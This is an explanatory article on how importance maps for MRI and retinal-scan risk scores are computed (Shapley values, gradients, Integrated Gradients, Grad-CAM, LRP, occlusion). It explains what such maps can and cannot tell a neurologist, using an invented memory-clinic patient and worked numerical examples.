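# Showing clinicians which brain regions drive a risk score: how importance maps on MRI and retinal scans work, and what they can and cannot tell a doctor

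## What does it mean to show which brain regions drive a risk score?

Machine-learning models can turn a medical scan into a risk score, a single number such as a person's chance of developing dementia or the apparent age of their brain. The score alone doesn't show a doctor which parts of the scan influenced it, so many of these models come with an importance map, a coloured overlay meant to show how much each part contributed. Engineers also call this a heatmap, a saliency map or a relevance map.

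In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman comes to a memory clinic because she keeps losing words and missing appointments, though her scores on the clinic's memory tests are normal. Software estimates from her MRI scan that her brain's age is 75. It shows this number beside a grey image of her brain, with a red patch deep in each temporal lobe. The patches cover the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories and which Alzheimer's disease damages early. Her neurologist has to decide what the red patches mean.

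Few neurologists face this decision yet. MRI is routine in dementia diagnosis, and hundreds of papers describe models that predict dementia from it, but Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026) reports that very few of these tools have reached memory clinics. *From research to clinical practice* (Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to a lack of agreement about how to design and introduce them. Still, at least one product that computes a brain age from an MRI scan has regulatory clearance, so the patient in this example is plausible.

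### From the scan to the score

A structural MRI scan records anatomy. The scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves to pick up a signal from hydrogen, most of it in water, and the strength of the signal varies between tissues. On the usual kind of scan, called T1-weighted, grey matter, white matter and the fluid around them appear in different shades, so a doctor can see where tissue has shrunk. The scan does not show amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. To look for amyloid, the clinic needs a blood test, a sample of spinal fluid or a different type of scan.

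The image consists of voxels, small cubes that often measure a millimetre on each side. A brain fills more than a million of them, and one hippocampus only a few thousand. Nobody can read a million contributions, so software usually aligns the patient's scan with an atlas, a standard division of the brain into named regions, and totals or averages the values inside each region. A cluster of red voxels is then reported as "hippocampus". This step can hide contributions from outside the brain. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, trained their models on images that still included the skull. If such a model relied on the bone, a table of brain regions would not show it.

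In eye care, the equivalent image is the fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye taken through the pupil. It shows the retina, its blood vessels and the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It is flat, so it is made of pixels rather than the voxels of an MRI scan, but the steps from image to score to coloured overlay are the same.

A model learns its score from labelled scans. Martin and colleagues used two kinds of label for 3,410 people from an American research collection. For diagnosis, the label was the clinical diagnosis made nearest in time to the scan, either Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition. For prognosis, the label was whether people with mild cognitive impairment (measurable problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia) had dementia three to four years later or still had only mild impairment after at least three years. During training,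 the model guesses the label for each scan, and a program compares the guess with the actual label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. The guesses improve over many rounds. These models reached 81% accuracy on diagnosis and 67% on prognosis, using a measure that weights both groups equally, so random guessing would score 50%.

The label applies to the whole scan and doesn't identify the hippocampus or any other region. In this collection, the diagnoses rested mainly on clinical and cognitive examination. Such a model learns to use regions that varied with the label in the training data, and a map is needed to show which regions those are.

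For brain age, the label is the person's age. Developers train a model on scans of healthy people until it predicts their ages well, then run it on a patient's scan and subtract the patient's true age from the prediction. Our patient's gap is seven years. *Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* (De Vries, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this gap predicts dementia. The study followed 799 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic for a median of 3.2 years, and 235 of them developed dementia. Each extra year of brain age was associated with a 6% higher risk of progressing to dementia, after adjustment for age, sex and a short cognitive test. Among patients like ours, who had complaints but normal test results, the figure was 9%. Among patients with mild cognitive impairment it was 3%, and with the study's main tool even that association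 faded once the researchers accounted for the ratings of shrinkage that clinics already make by eye.

The 9% increase in risk per year of gap compounds, so a seven-year gap would put our patient at about 1.8 times the risk of a similar woman with no gap. But dementia was uncommon in her group, where 39 of the 412 patients developed it. The score was better at reassurance. Patients whose brains looked at least 2.6 years younger than their actual age had a 99% chance of remaining free of dementia after two years and 91% after ten. Any single gap also calls for caution, because the main tool missed patients' true ages by 6.6 years on average and the clinic's eight scanners shifted the estimates by different amounts. Some of that 6.6-year error presumably reflects disease, which the gap is meant to detect. The authors' affiliations include Combinostics, which makes the other of the two tools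 in the study.

A high brain age also doesn't show which disorder a patient has. *Brain aging patterns among nine neurological disorders* (2026) compared 2,698 patients with 45,900 healthy people and found that brain age was raised most in Alzheimer's disease, but also in addiction, schizophrenia and depression. De Vries and colleagues show scans of patients who had different brain ages despite being matched on age, scanner, test score and visual ratings of shrinkage. A neurologist comparing two such scans would reasonably ask where in the brain the difference lies.

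An importance map divides a single prediction among the parts of a scan. It is easy to confuse with a coloured picture that displays many predictions at once. *AI-aided measures of brain age offer insights on dementia, more* (Newcomb, 2026) describes a picture of this second kind, produced by a University of Southern California model that estimates a separate age for every voxel, with warm colours where tissue looks old for the person.

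### What a red hippocampus can mean

The neurologist could take the red patch to mean that the model used the hippocampus to arrive at 75, that this patient's hippocampus is diseased, or that the hippocampus is what puts the patient at risk. Each claim needs different evidence, and an importance map is built to support only the first.

"The model used it" is a statement about software. It means, roughly, that different values in those voxels would have produced a different score, which can be true whether the model is good or terrible.

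Calling a brain region diseased requires knowing what normal tissue looks like. The hippocampus shrinks in healthy people too. *Changes in hippocampal volume during a preceding 10-year period* reports an average loss of 1.2% a year between the ages of 58 and 68 in men with normal cognition, with losses over the decade ranging from under 1% to 20%. A small hippocampus also doesn't reliably mean a poor memory. Clark, Monk and colleagues (2020), in *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*, scanned 217 healthy people and found little evidence that hippocampal volume affected how well they did on tasks that rely on the hippocampus. A brain-age model could properly base its estimate on a hippocampus that is small but within the normal range.

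"It causes the risk" is a stronger claim still, because it implies that changing the hippocampus would change the patient's prospects. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) gives two counterexamples to reading causes off a predictive model. They concern experiments in which a model predicts a person's response from brain activity, but they also apply to risk scores because the logic depends only on what causes what. Suppose first that a hidden process affects two brain regions and, separately, the outcome. Both regions then help to predict the outcome, though neither causes it. In dementia, the hidden process might be a disease that shrinks the hippocampus but does its decisive harm elsewhere. Now suppose instead that one region affects a second, which in turn affects the outcome. Once the model includes the second region, the first adds nothing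 to the prediction, so the model can leave it out even though it is a genuine cause. An importance map can therefore highlight a region that does not cause the outcome, or miss one that does, even when the model predicts well. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) adds that, where hidden common causes are possible, distinguishing real causes of a response from candidates requires further assumptions, however much more of the same data is collected.

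Head movement is a case where the claim about the model is true but the claims about disease and cause are false. *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions* (Moqadam, Dadar and Zeighami, 2024) used scans of 121 healthy adults with an average age of 26. Each person had one scan lying still and two while nodding on cue, with more nodding in one than in the other. A model based on the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicted ages 3.46 years higher from the scans with the most nodding than from the still scans of the same people. For a model based on grey matter density, the difference was 2.35 years. Movement degrades the image, so software tends to measure the cortex as thinner than it is, which resembles the thinning that comes with age.

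Moqadam and colleagues drew no importance maps, but we can infer what one would have to show. These models take only brain measurements as input, so any method that divides the score among its inputs must assign the extra years to some part of the brain. The map would correctly describe the model, which did use those measurements. But the brain was as healthy as it had been in the still scan, and no region of it was raising the person's risk of disease.

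How much this matters depends on the tool. Hanson, Adkins and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the reliability of brain age algorithms*, ran scans from the same nodding experiment through five brain-age programs. The average error of brainageR, the main tool in the Amsterdam study, rose from 4.0 years on still scans to 7.2 on the worst ones, while pyment's rose only from 3.1 to 3.3. Older people and people with dementia move more in the scanner than healthy young adults, so the problem is likely to be worse in a memory clinic than in this experiment. For our patient, ten minutes of moving in the scanner could plausibly account for a good part of the seven years.

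Specialists also treat these claims as one. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), a survey of about 400 studies, illustrates the explanation of one Alzheimer's diagnosis with the phrase "finding affected brain regions responsible for the decision". This wording equates the regions affected in the patient with the regions that drove the model's decision, but the neurologist needs to find out whether they are the same.

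### One patient or the whole model

Rahman and colleagues use the example to introduce a different distinction, between explaining a single prediction (a "local" explanation) and explaining how a model behaves across all its cases (a "global" one). The neurologist wants to know about one woman's score of 75. A developer or a regulator wants to know what the model generally relies on, and whether it has learned misleading patterns from its training data. According to the survey, global explanations are hard to obtain, so researchers mostly explain single cases. They often then average the single-case maps over a group, as Martin and colleagues did for dementia.

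A map averaged over many patients can be wrong for one of them. Suppose a model relies on the hippocampus in most patients and on enlarged fluid spaces in a minority. The average map will highlight the hippocampus, which would be a false explanation of the score for a patient in the minority. Individual maps, in turn, can hide patterns that only appear over many cases. For example, a doctor who looks at one map at a time would struggle to notice that the model relies on the edge of the image whenever a scan comes from a certain hospital.

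### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Even if the neurologist wants to claim only that the model used the hippocampus in this patient, she still has to ask whether the map is right about that. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Its example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decision. The program's text may be convincing, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the decision depended on. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

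An importance map can look sensible to a doctor without showing anything about the model. Neurologists expect dementia to involve the hippocampus, so if a program ignored the model and colored the hippocampus red on every scan, its maps would seem reasonable to them. A faithful map of a bad model might instead highlight the skull or a streak left by movement. That map would look wrong to a doctor, which would help reveal the model's flaw.

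Experts cannot tell whether a map is faithful by judging whether it looks right, because they do not know what goes on inside the model. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) make this argument about medical heatmaps in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*. To test plausibility, they asked neurosurgeons how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgment. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as erasing the highlighted parts of the image and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Jin and colleagues also reviewed 102 papers that applied or proposed explanation methods in medical imaging, and more than half had neither run a computational test of the explanations nor asked physicians to assess them. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* (2026) warns that a map can highlight large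 anatomical structures while the model is using scanner artefacts elsewhere. Different methods can also produce different maps from the same model and the same scan.

### What the map is supposed to do for a doctor

Developers hope that a map will let the doctor check the score against the scan. If the map marks the hippocampus in red, she can see whether it is in fact small for a woman of 68. They also hope the map will expose errors, such as red on a blurred strip of cortex, and so help her decide how much to trust that particular score. Jin and colleagues add the case in which a doctor disagrees with the model's score and wants to know what it was based on. These uses require only that the map be faithful, because the doctor supplies the judgment about disease.

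A doctor needs more from the map when she uses it to decide what to examine next. Red in the hippocampus might prompt her to order more detailed memory testing or a test for amyloid, and red in the white matter might prompt a closer look at blood pressure. She is treating the colour as a clue to the patient's illness, so even a map that shows exactly which regions the model used can mislead her if the model used a region for some reason other than disease.

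*Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (Hafeez, Memon and colleagues, 2025) reports that both doctors and patients insist on knowing why a computer made its diagnosis, and gives this as a leading reason such systems have not entered routine practice. An importance map is an obvious way to respond. But a worried patient who is told "the program gave weight to this part of your scan" will very likely hear "this part of your brain is making you ill", so the doctor who shows her the map has to explain the difference.

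It takes an experiment to find out whether a map helps with any of these jobs. The standard design is the reader study, in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without an aid. Researchers have used reader studies to test whether doctors become more accurate when they see the map.

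## How is a region's importance calculated and drawn on a scan?

Developers calculate a region's importance in one of two ways. Some measure each brain region, train a model on the measurements and divide the risk score among them. Others give the whole scan to a neural network, trace the score back to individual voxels and then group the voxels into regions. Both methods involve decisions that the finished map does not show, and some of those decisions can change whether a region is highlighted.

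### Measuring the regions first

Software can outline the structures on an MRI scan and measure them, giving a row of numbers for each person, such as the volume of the left hippocampus and the thickness of the cortex in one fold of the temporal lobe. *Predicting the progression of MCI and Alzheimer's disease on structural brain integrity* used such measurements, along with age, sex, education, spinal-fluid findings and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, to train a model to predict who would develop mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The model was made of many small decision trees.

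Some models are designed to add up one term per region, so each region's contribution is the size of its term. In most models, however, the effect of one measurement depends on the others. For example, an invented model might give a 10% risk of dementia to someone with neither a small hippocampus nor large ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). A small hippocampus alone raises the risk to 20%, large ventricles alone raise it to 14%, and the two together raise it to 34%. A small hippocampus therefore adds 10 points if the ventricles are not large and 20 points if they are, so it is unclear how much of the 24-point rise to attribute to it.

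The number of points a region adds to the risk score depends on which regions were added before it. The hippocampus adds 10 points if it is added first, but 20 if it is added after the ventricles. There is no reason to prefer one order over another, so the Shapley value is the average of a region's contributions over all possible orders. Game theorists devised it to divide a team's winnings among its members.

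| Order | Hippocampus adds | Ventricles add |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 14 (from 20% to 34%) |
| Ventricles first | 20 (from 14% to 34%) | 4 (from 10% to 14%) |
| Average | 15 | 9 |

The hippocampus gets 15 points and the ventricles 9, which together make up the 24. For any number of measurements the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

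Here $F$ is the full set of measurements, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out measurement $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the measurements in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the measurements in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two measurements, each of the two possible groups gets a weight of one half, as in the table.

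Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the software through which most researchers now encounter Shapley values. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive way of dividing a score that meets three requirements. The contributions and the starting value must add up to the score. A missing feature must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, its contribution must not fall. The proof assumes there is some way to remove a feature, which is difficult in practice.

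A model trained on complete data usually cannot accept missing measurements, so SHAP keeps the known measurements and averages the model's output over values the missing ones might take. Ideally, those values would be plausible given the known ones. A common shortcut treats the measurements as independent and takes the missing values from other people in the training data. This can pair a badly shrunken hippocampus with another person's youthful ventricles, and it changes the SHAP values where regions tend to shrink together.

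The number of groups is also a problem, because it doubles with every added measurement. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* had 179 brain measurements, and the number of possible groups has 54 digits. The study combined the measurements into 16 sets, such as the frontal lobe, the ventricles and the cerebellum, which reduced the number of groups to 65,536 but left only one value for the whole frontal lobe. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. With the right weights, the regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

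The program then colours the atlas, filling the outline of the hippocampus with the shade for 15 points and the ventricles with the shade for 9. Every voxel in a region gets the same colour, so a red hippocampus doesn't show which part of it mattered.

Published rankings often show instead the average size of a region's Shapley value over a whole group, ignoring plus and minus signs. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, a study of adolescents, the thickness of the left and right precuneus (an area at the back of the brain, near the midline) ranked highest, with averages of 0.44 and 0.41 in the units of that model's output. A region could reach 0.44 by raising the output in half the group and lowering it in the other half. The important regions can also differ between individuals. Rahman and colleagues describe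 a brain-age study in which they varied markedly between people of similar background whose predictions were wrong by similar amounts.

### Gradients

A neural network can take the whole scan as input instead of separate measurements of regions such as the hippocampus. It passes the image through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results. In many networks, it then sets a negative sum to zero. Neurons in early layers respond to small local patterns, later ones combine these patterns, and the last layer produces the score.

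To compare the methods, it helps to write the invented risk model as a formula. Let $h$ run from 0 for a normal hippocampus to 1 for one as small as the patient's, and let $v$ do the same for the ventricles. Then

$$\text{risk}=10+10h+4v+10hv$$

gives all four of the percentages above. The last term is the extra 10 points that appear only when both abnormalities are present.

The simplest voxel map is the gradient, the slope of the score $S$ with respect to each voxel $x_i$:

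$$M_i=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The program runs the scan through the network once to get the score. It then works backwards through the layers, with the same calculus that adjusts the weights during training, and ends with one number per voxel. That number is how fast the score would change if the voxel became slightly brighter. In the invented model, the slopes for the patient with both abnormalities are 20 for the hippocampus and 14 for the ventricles. They add up to 34, ten more than the rise that needs explaining, because both include the 10 points that the abnormalities produce jointly. (That 34 is also the patient's risk is an accident of the numbers.)

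A slope can also miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the input accounts for the whole score. Similarly, if a hippocampus on a scan were so small that a little more shrinkage would not change the risk score, the gradient map would leave it uncoloured.

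Gradient maps tend to look speckled too. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the slope for a single pixel can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the results:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

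On photographs, SmoothGrad maps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on scans from about 45,000 people, using 10% noise and 20 copies. A SmoothGrad map still shows slopes, so its values do not add up to the score and do not represent years of brain age or points of risk.

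Input × Gradient multiplies each slope by the voxel's own value:

$$A_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives that input's exact contribution to the total if the model only multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. But an input of zero always gets an importance of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised it correctly. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted scan, so enlarged ventricles could have a large effect on a score and still receive little colour.

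Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat-score problem by collecting slopes along a path. The developer picks a reference scan $x'$ that stands for "nothing unusual". The program blends it into the patient's scan in small, even steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each voxel's average by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value:

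$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial S\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat-score example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. The values always add up to the difference between the two scores, apart from rounding. Using 20 to 300 steps usually brings the sum within 5% of that difference, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and adding steps if the gap is larger.

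For the invented risk model, Integrated Gradients gives 15 points to the hippocampus and 9 to the ventricles, the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while the Shapley values split the change equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

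They also argued that their method was the only one to satisfy certain natural requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and gives four revised sets of requirements that do single out the method within a class of methods. Such theorems are useful, but they only establish which method follows from which requirements, not whether a neurologist should want those requirements. The split between 1 and 3 shows how hard that is to decide.

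### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward calculation before it reaches the voxels. By its last convolutional layer, a network has turned the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which marks where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the slope of the score with respect to every cell of a feature map $A^k$ and averages these slopes into one weight $\alpha_k$ for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

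$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and an MRI network has a third index for depth. Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it on top.

The grid is coarse. It had 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, in networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested on photographs. The same reduction on an MRI scan would give cells 16 millimetres wide, each about as large as a hippocampus. The rounded blobs that doctors see come from enlarging the grid, so the position of a blob's edge means very little. Because the formula discards negative totals, a region that lowered the patient's risk score cannot appear on the map.

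Grad-CAM is nonetheless the most common choice for brain scans. In one review of the field, Siegel and colleagues counted 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its close relatives, compared with five of layer-wise relevance propagation, the next most common method. In their own tests, however, Grad-CAM often missed the right region.

Some models combine Grad-CAM with Shapley values. *Imaging-genetics-based dementia risk prediction using deep survival neural networks* describes a network that condenses an MRI scan into a few image features and adds age, sex and genes to estimate dementia risk. The researchers used a version of SHAP for neural networks to divide the risk among these inputs, and one image feature and age contributed most. The Shapley value doesn't show where in the brain the feature comes from, so they drew a Grad-CAM map of it. The map shows a doctor which tissue shaped the feature, but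 not how much the feature contributed to the risk, which the Shapley value measures.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron $k$ then returns its relevance $R_k$ to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

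$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives and passes it on in the same way until it reaches the voxels. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. Positive relevance in a voxel is evidence for the diagnosis and negative relevance is evidence against it.

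The division breaks down when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. If they are 9 and −8.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the shares become enormous. One variant therefore adds a small constant to the denominator. Another separates the positive contributions $z^+$ from the negative ones $z^-$ and weights them differently:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\left((1+\beta)\frac{z^+_{ik}}{\sum_h z^+_{hk}}-\beta\,\frac{z^-_{ik}}{\sum_h z^-_{hk}}\right)R_k$$

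The value of $\beta$ matters a great deal. For example, suppose a neuron has a relevance of 12 and draws on three patches of the scan, with the made-up contributions below.

| Patch | Contribution | Basic rule | β = 0 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 9 | 9 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Ventricles | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Healthy-looking cortex | −3 | −3 | 0 | −48 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All three rules keep the total at 12. With β = 0 the cortex disappears from the map, and with β = 4 it becomes the most prominent patch. Published brain studies have used both settings. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, concentrated on β = 0 for Alzheimer's disease because higher values can suppress a small damaged structure among healthy tissue. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*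 set β to 4 on the grounds that it worked well in practice.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and note that different algorithms with different results can satisfy them. The LRP map of a scan therefore depends on the rules chosen, often a different one for each part of the network. According to Siegel and colleagues, LRP with the basic rule in every layer gives the same map as Input × Gradient.

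### Taking a region out

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. The program covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Early versions slid a patch across a photograph. With an atlas, a developer can instead replace one whole region $r$ at a time:

$$O_r=S(x)-S(x\text{ with region }r\text{ replaced})$$

An atlas of 191 regions, the number Siegel and colleagues used for their brain-age maps, requires 191 extra runs of the model. The result is in the units of the score and is easy to explain to a doctor.

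However, the values do not divide the score among the regions. In the invented risk model, making the hippocampus normal lowers the risk from 34% to 14%, and making the ventricles normal lowers it from 34% to 20%. Occlusion therefore assigns them 20 and 14 percentage points, the same double counting as with the gradient. Occlusion can also undercount. If the left and right hippocampus carry the same information and either one is enough for the model's prediction, removing one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by removing regions in every combination.

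The choice of what replaces a removed region also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by blanking a region in all the scans and training new models on them. This is a good way to test whether the rest of the brain contains the same information, but it does not show what the original model did with the region.

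### Important compared with what?

Several of these methods need a reference input, which software usually sets to zero by default. For photographs, a black image is a tolerable way to represent the absence of content. On a brain scan, as Siegel and colleagues point out, a voxel of zero intensity is either outside the brain or a fault in the image. Replacing the hippocampus with zeros therefore produces a value that compares the patient's hippocampus with a black cavity in the temporal lobe, whereas the neurologist would like to compare it with a healthy hippocampus.

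The brightness that zero stands for varies between programs. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2025) rescaled each scan so that its average intensity was zero, a common step. After that, an input of zero is a medium grey, and a black voxel has a negative value.

An average scan is a more natural reference. Siegel and colleagues averaged 10,000 training scans for DeepLift, a method that compares each neuron's activity on the patient's scan with its activity on the reference. They still call such averages ad hoc, which is partly why they preferred SmoothGrad, which needs no reference. An average of thousands of brains is blurred and matches no real person's brain. It also represents the typical participant, who may be much younger than the patient.

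That last point can change what a doctor sees. For a model that only adds weighted measurements, and with the measurements treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as the weight times the patient's distance from the average:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

Suppose a brain-age model adds eight years for every cubic centimetre of hippocampus lost, and the 68-year-old patient from the memory clinic has 3.0 cubic centimetres. If the average in the training data is 3.5, her hippocampus contributes four years. If the developer compares her only with women of 68, who average, say, 3.2, it contributes 1.6 years. The red patch on the map is then less than half as strong, although the model and the scan are the same.

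The starting value also changes. If the model's average prediction over the training data is 55, the contributions on her map must add up to 20 years, the difference between 55 and her score of 75. Thirteen of those years are there because she is 68. A neurologist who takes the map as an explanation of the seven-year gap between her age and her score would mistake ordinary ageing for a warning sign. To explain only the gap, the developer has to use reference brains whose age the model predicts as 68.

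### From voxels to named regions

Most pipelines line up a scan with the atlas using a template, a standard brain on which the atlas is already drawn. Siegel and colleagues used a linear alignment, which shifts, rotates and stretches the whole head evenly. Individual structures still differ from the template after this step, so the researchers warped the atlas outlines to fit each person. Böhle and colleagues instead warped the scans to fit the template. This lines up the regions, but stretching a shrunken hippocampus towards standard size may also remove some of the shrinkage the model is supposed to detect.

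When the hippocampus shrinks, fluid replaces tissue at its edge, so part of the evidence of shrinkage lies just outside it. Because a strict outline would assign those voxels to the neighbouring fluid space, Siegel and colleagues widened their outlines by two millimetres in most of their tests.

Then the program must reduce thousands of voxel values to one number per region. For example, a frontal region might have 1,000 voxels, 980 with a value of 0.1 and 20 with a value of 10, while a hippocampus might have 50 voxels, all with a value of 2.

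| Region | Voxels | Sum | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal region | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Hippocampus | 50 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

The frontal region is about three times as important as the hippocampus when measured by the sum of voxel scores, but the hippocampus is nearly seven times as important when measured by the mean. The frontal region ranks first again when measured by the 99th percentile, the value that only the top 1% of voxels match or exceed, because it contains a small hot spot.

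Böhle and colleagues found that their regional sums closely followed region size, so they also divided each sum by the number of voxels in the region. They then compared each patient's value with the average for healthy people, whose maps also show some importance. Siegel and colleagues ranked regions for brain age by the 99th percentile of their voxel values. They reasoned that a mean would hide a small but real signal in a large region, and that a few stray voxels could push a small region too high. The percentile gives only weak protection against stray voxels in a very small region, where it is almost the same as the maximum.

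If a method's voxel values add up to the score, as with Integrated Gradients, the regional sums do too. A doctor can then read "hippocampus: four years" as the hippocampus contributing four years to the score. A mean or percentile only lets the doctor rank the regions.

This works only if the program keeps the plus and minus signs, but positive and negative values can cancel when added together. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a retinal photograph from a person with diabetes, the edges of the lesions had positive values and the interiors had negative ones. A lesion that mattered a great deal could therefore get a total near zero. Taking absolute values prevents this but hides whether a region raised or lowered the score. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values in their main brain tests because they only wanted to know which regions the model used. When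 they studied why patients with multiple sclerosis have brains that look old, they kept only the positive values because they wanted to know what pushed the predicted age up.

### From numbers to colours

Most voxel maps are too grainy to show directly, so developers blur them. Siegel and colleagues used a blur four millimetres wide for their main tests and eight millimetres for the multiple sclerosis comparison. The hippocampus is about a centimetre thick, so the wider blur will spread some of its colour into the surrounding tissue and some of that tissue's colour into it.

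A common next step is to divide each map by its own highest value, or by its 99th percentile. This gives maps from different people similar brightness, which is convenient for research but can mislead in a clinic, because every patient's map will contain something bright red whether the model put the risk at 2% or at 60%. Juglan and colleagues scaled their brain maps from 0 to 1, chose a separate threshold for each group of participants, averaged the five most confident predictions in the group and laid the result on one representative brain. Such a picture can suggest where the model was sensitive in those five people, but it cannot be used to compare the strength of the effect between groups.

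The threshold determines how much of the map is shown. Siegel and colleagues tried several thresholds, from none to one that hides 99% of voxels, and chose the strictest because it scored best in nearly all their tests. It leaves only a few sharp spots, so a reader could easily conclude that the model relied on those alone, when the hidden voxels may together have contributed more.

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a simple display can hide. For a photograph of a fireboat, the researchers made each pixel's brightness proportional to its importance. Only about 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total importance. The highest value was about 25 times that of some pixels that made up the top three-quarters of the total, so on a screen with 255 brightness levels these weaker pixels appeared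 at about level 10 and looked black. Capping values at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to five and made them visible, but it also made the strongest 1% of pixels look alike.

The same problem appeared on a retinal photograph with severe diabetic eye disease. The simple display left out many of the small bleeds and bulging vessels, especially at the lower right, although the network had graded the disease correctly and the data contained values for those lesions. Two ophthalmologists preferred the capped version because it marked the features they would use for diagnosis. Their preference is good evidence that the simple display omitted useful information, but not that the map was faithful. The paper also recommends filling small holes and deleting isolated specks, but notes that this could misrepresent a model that does rely on a speckled texture.

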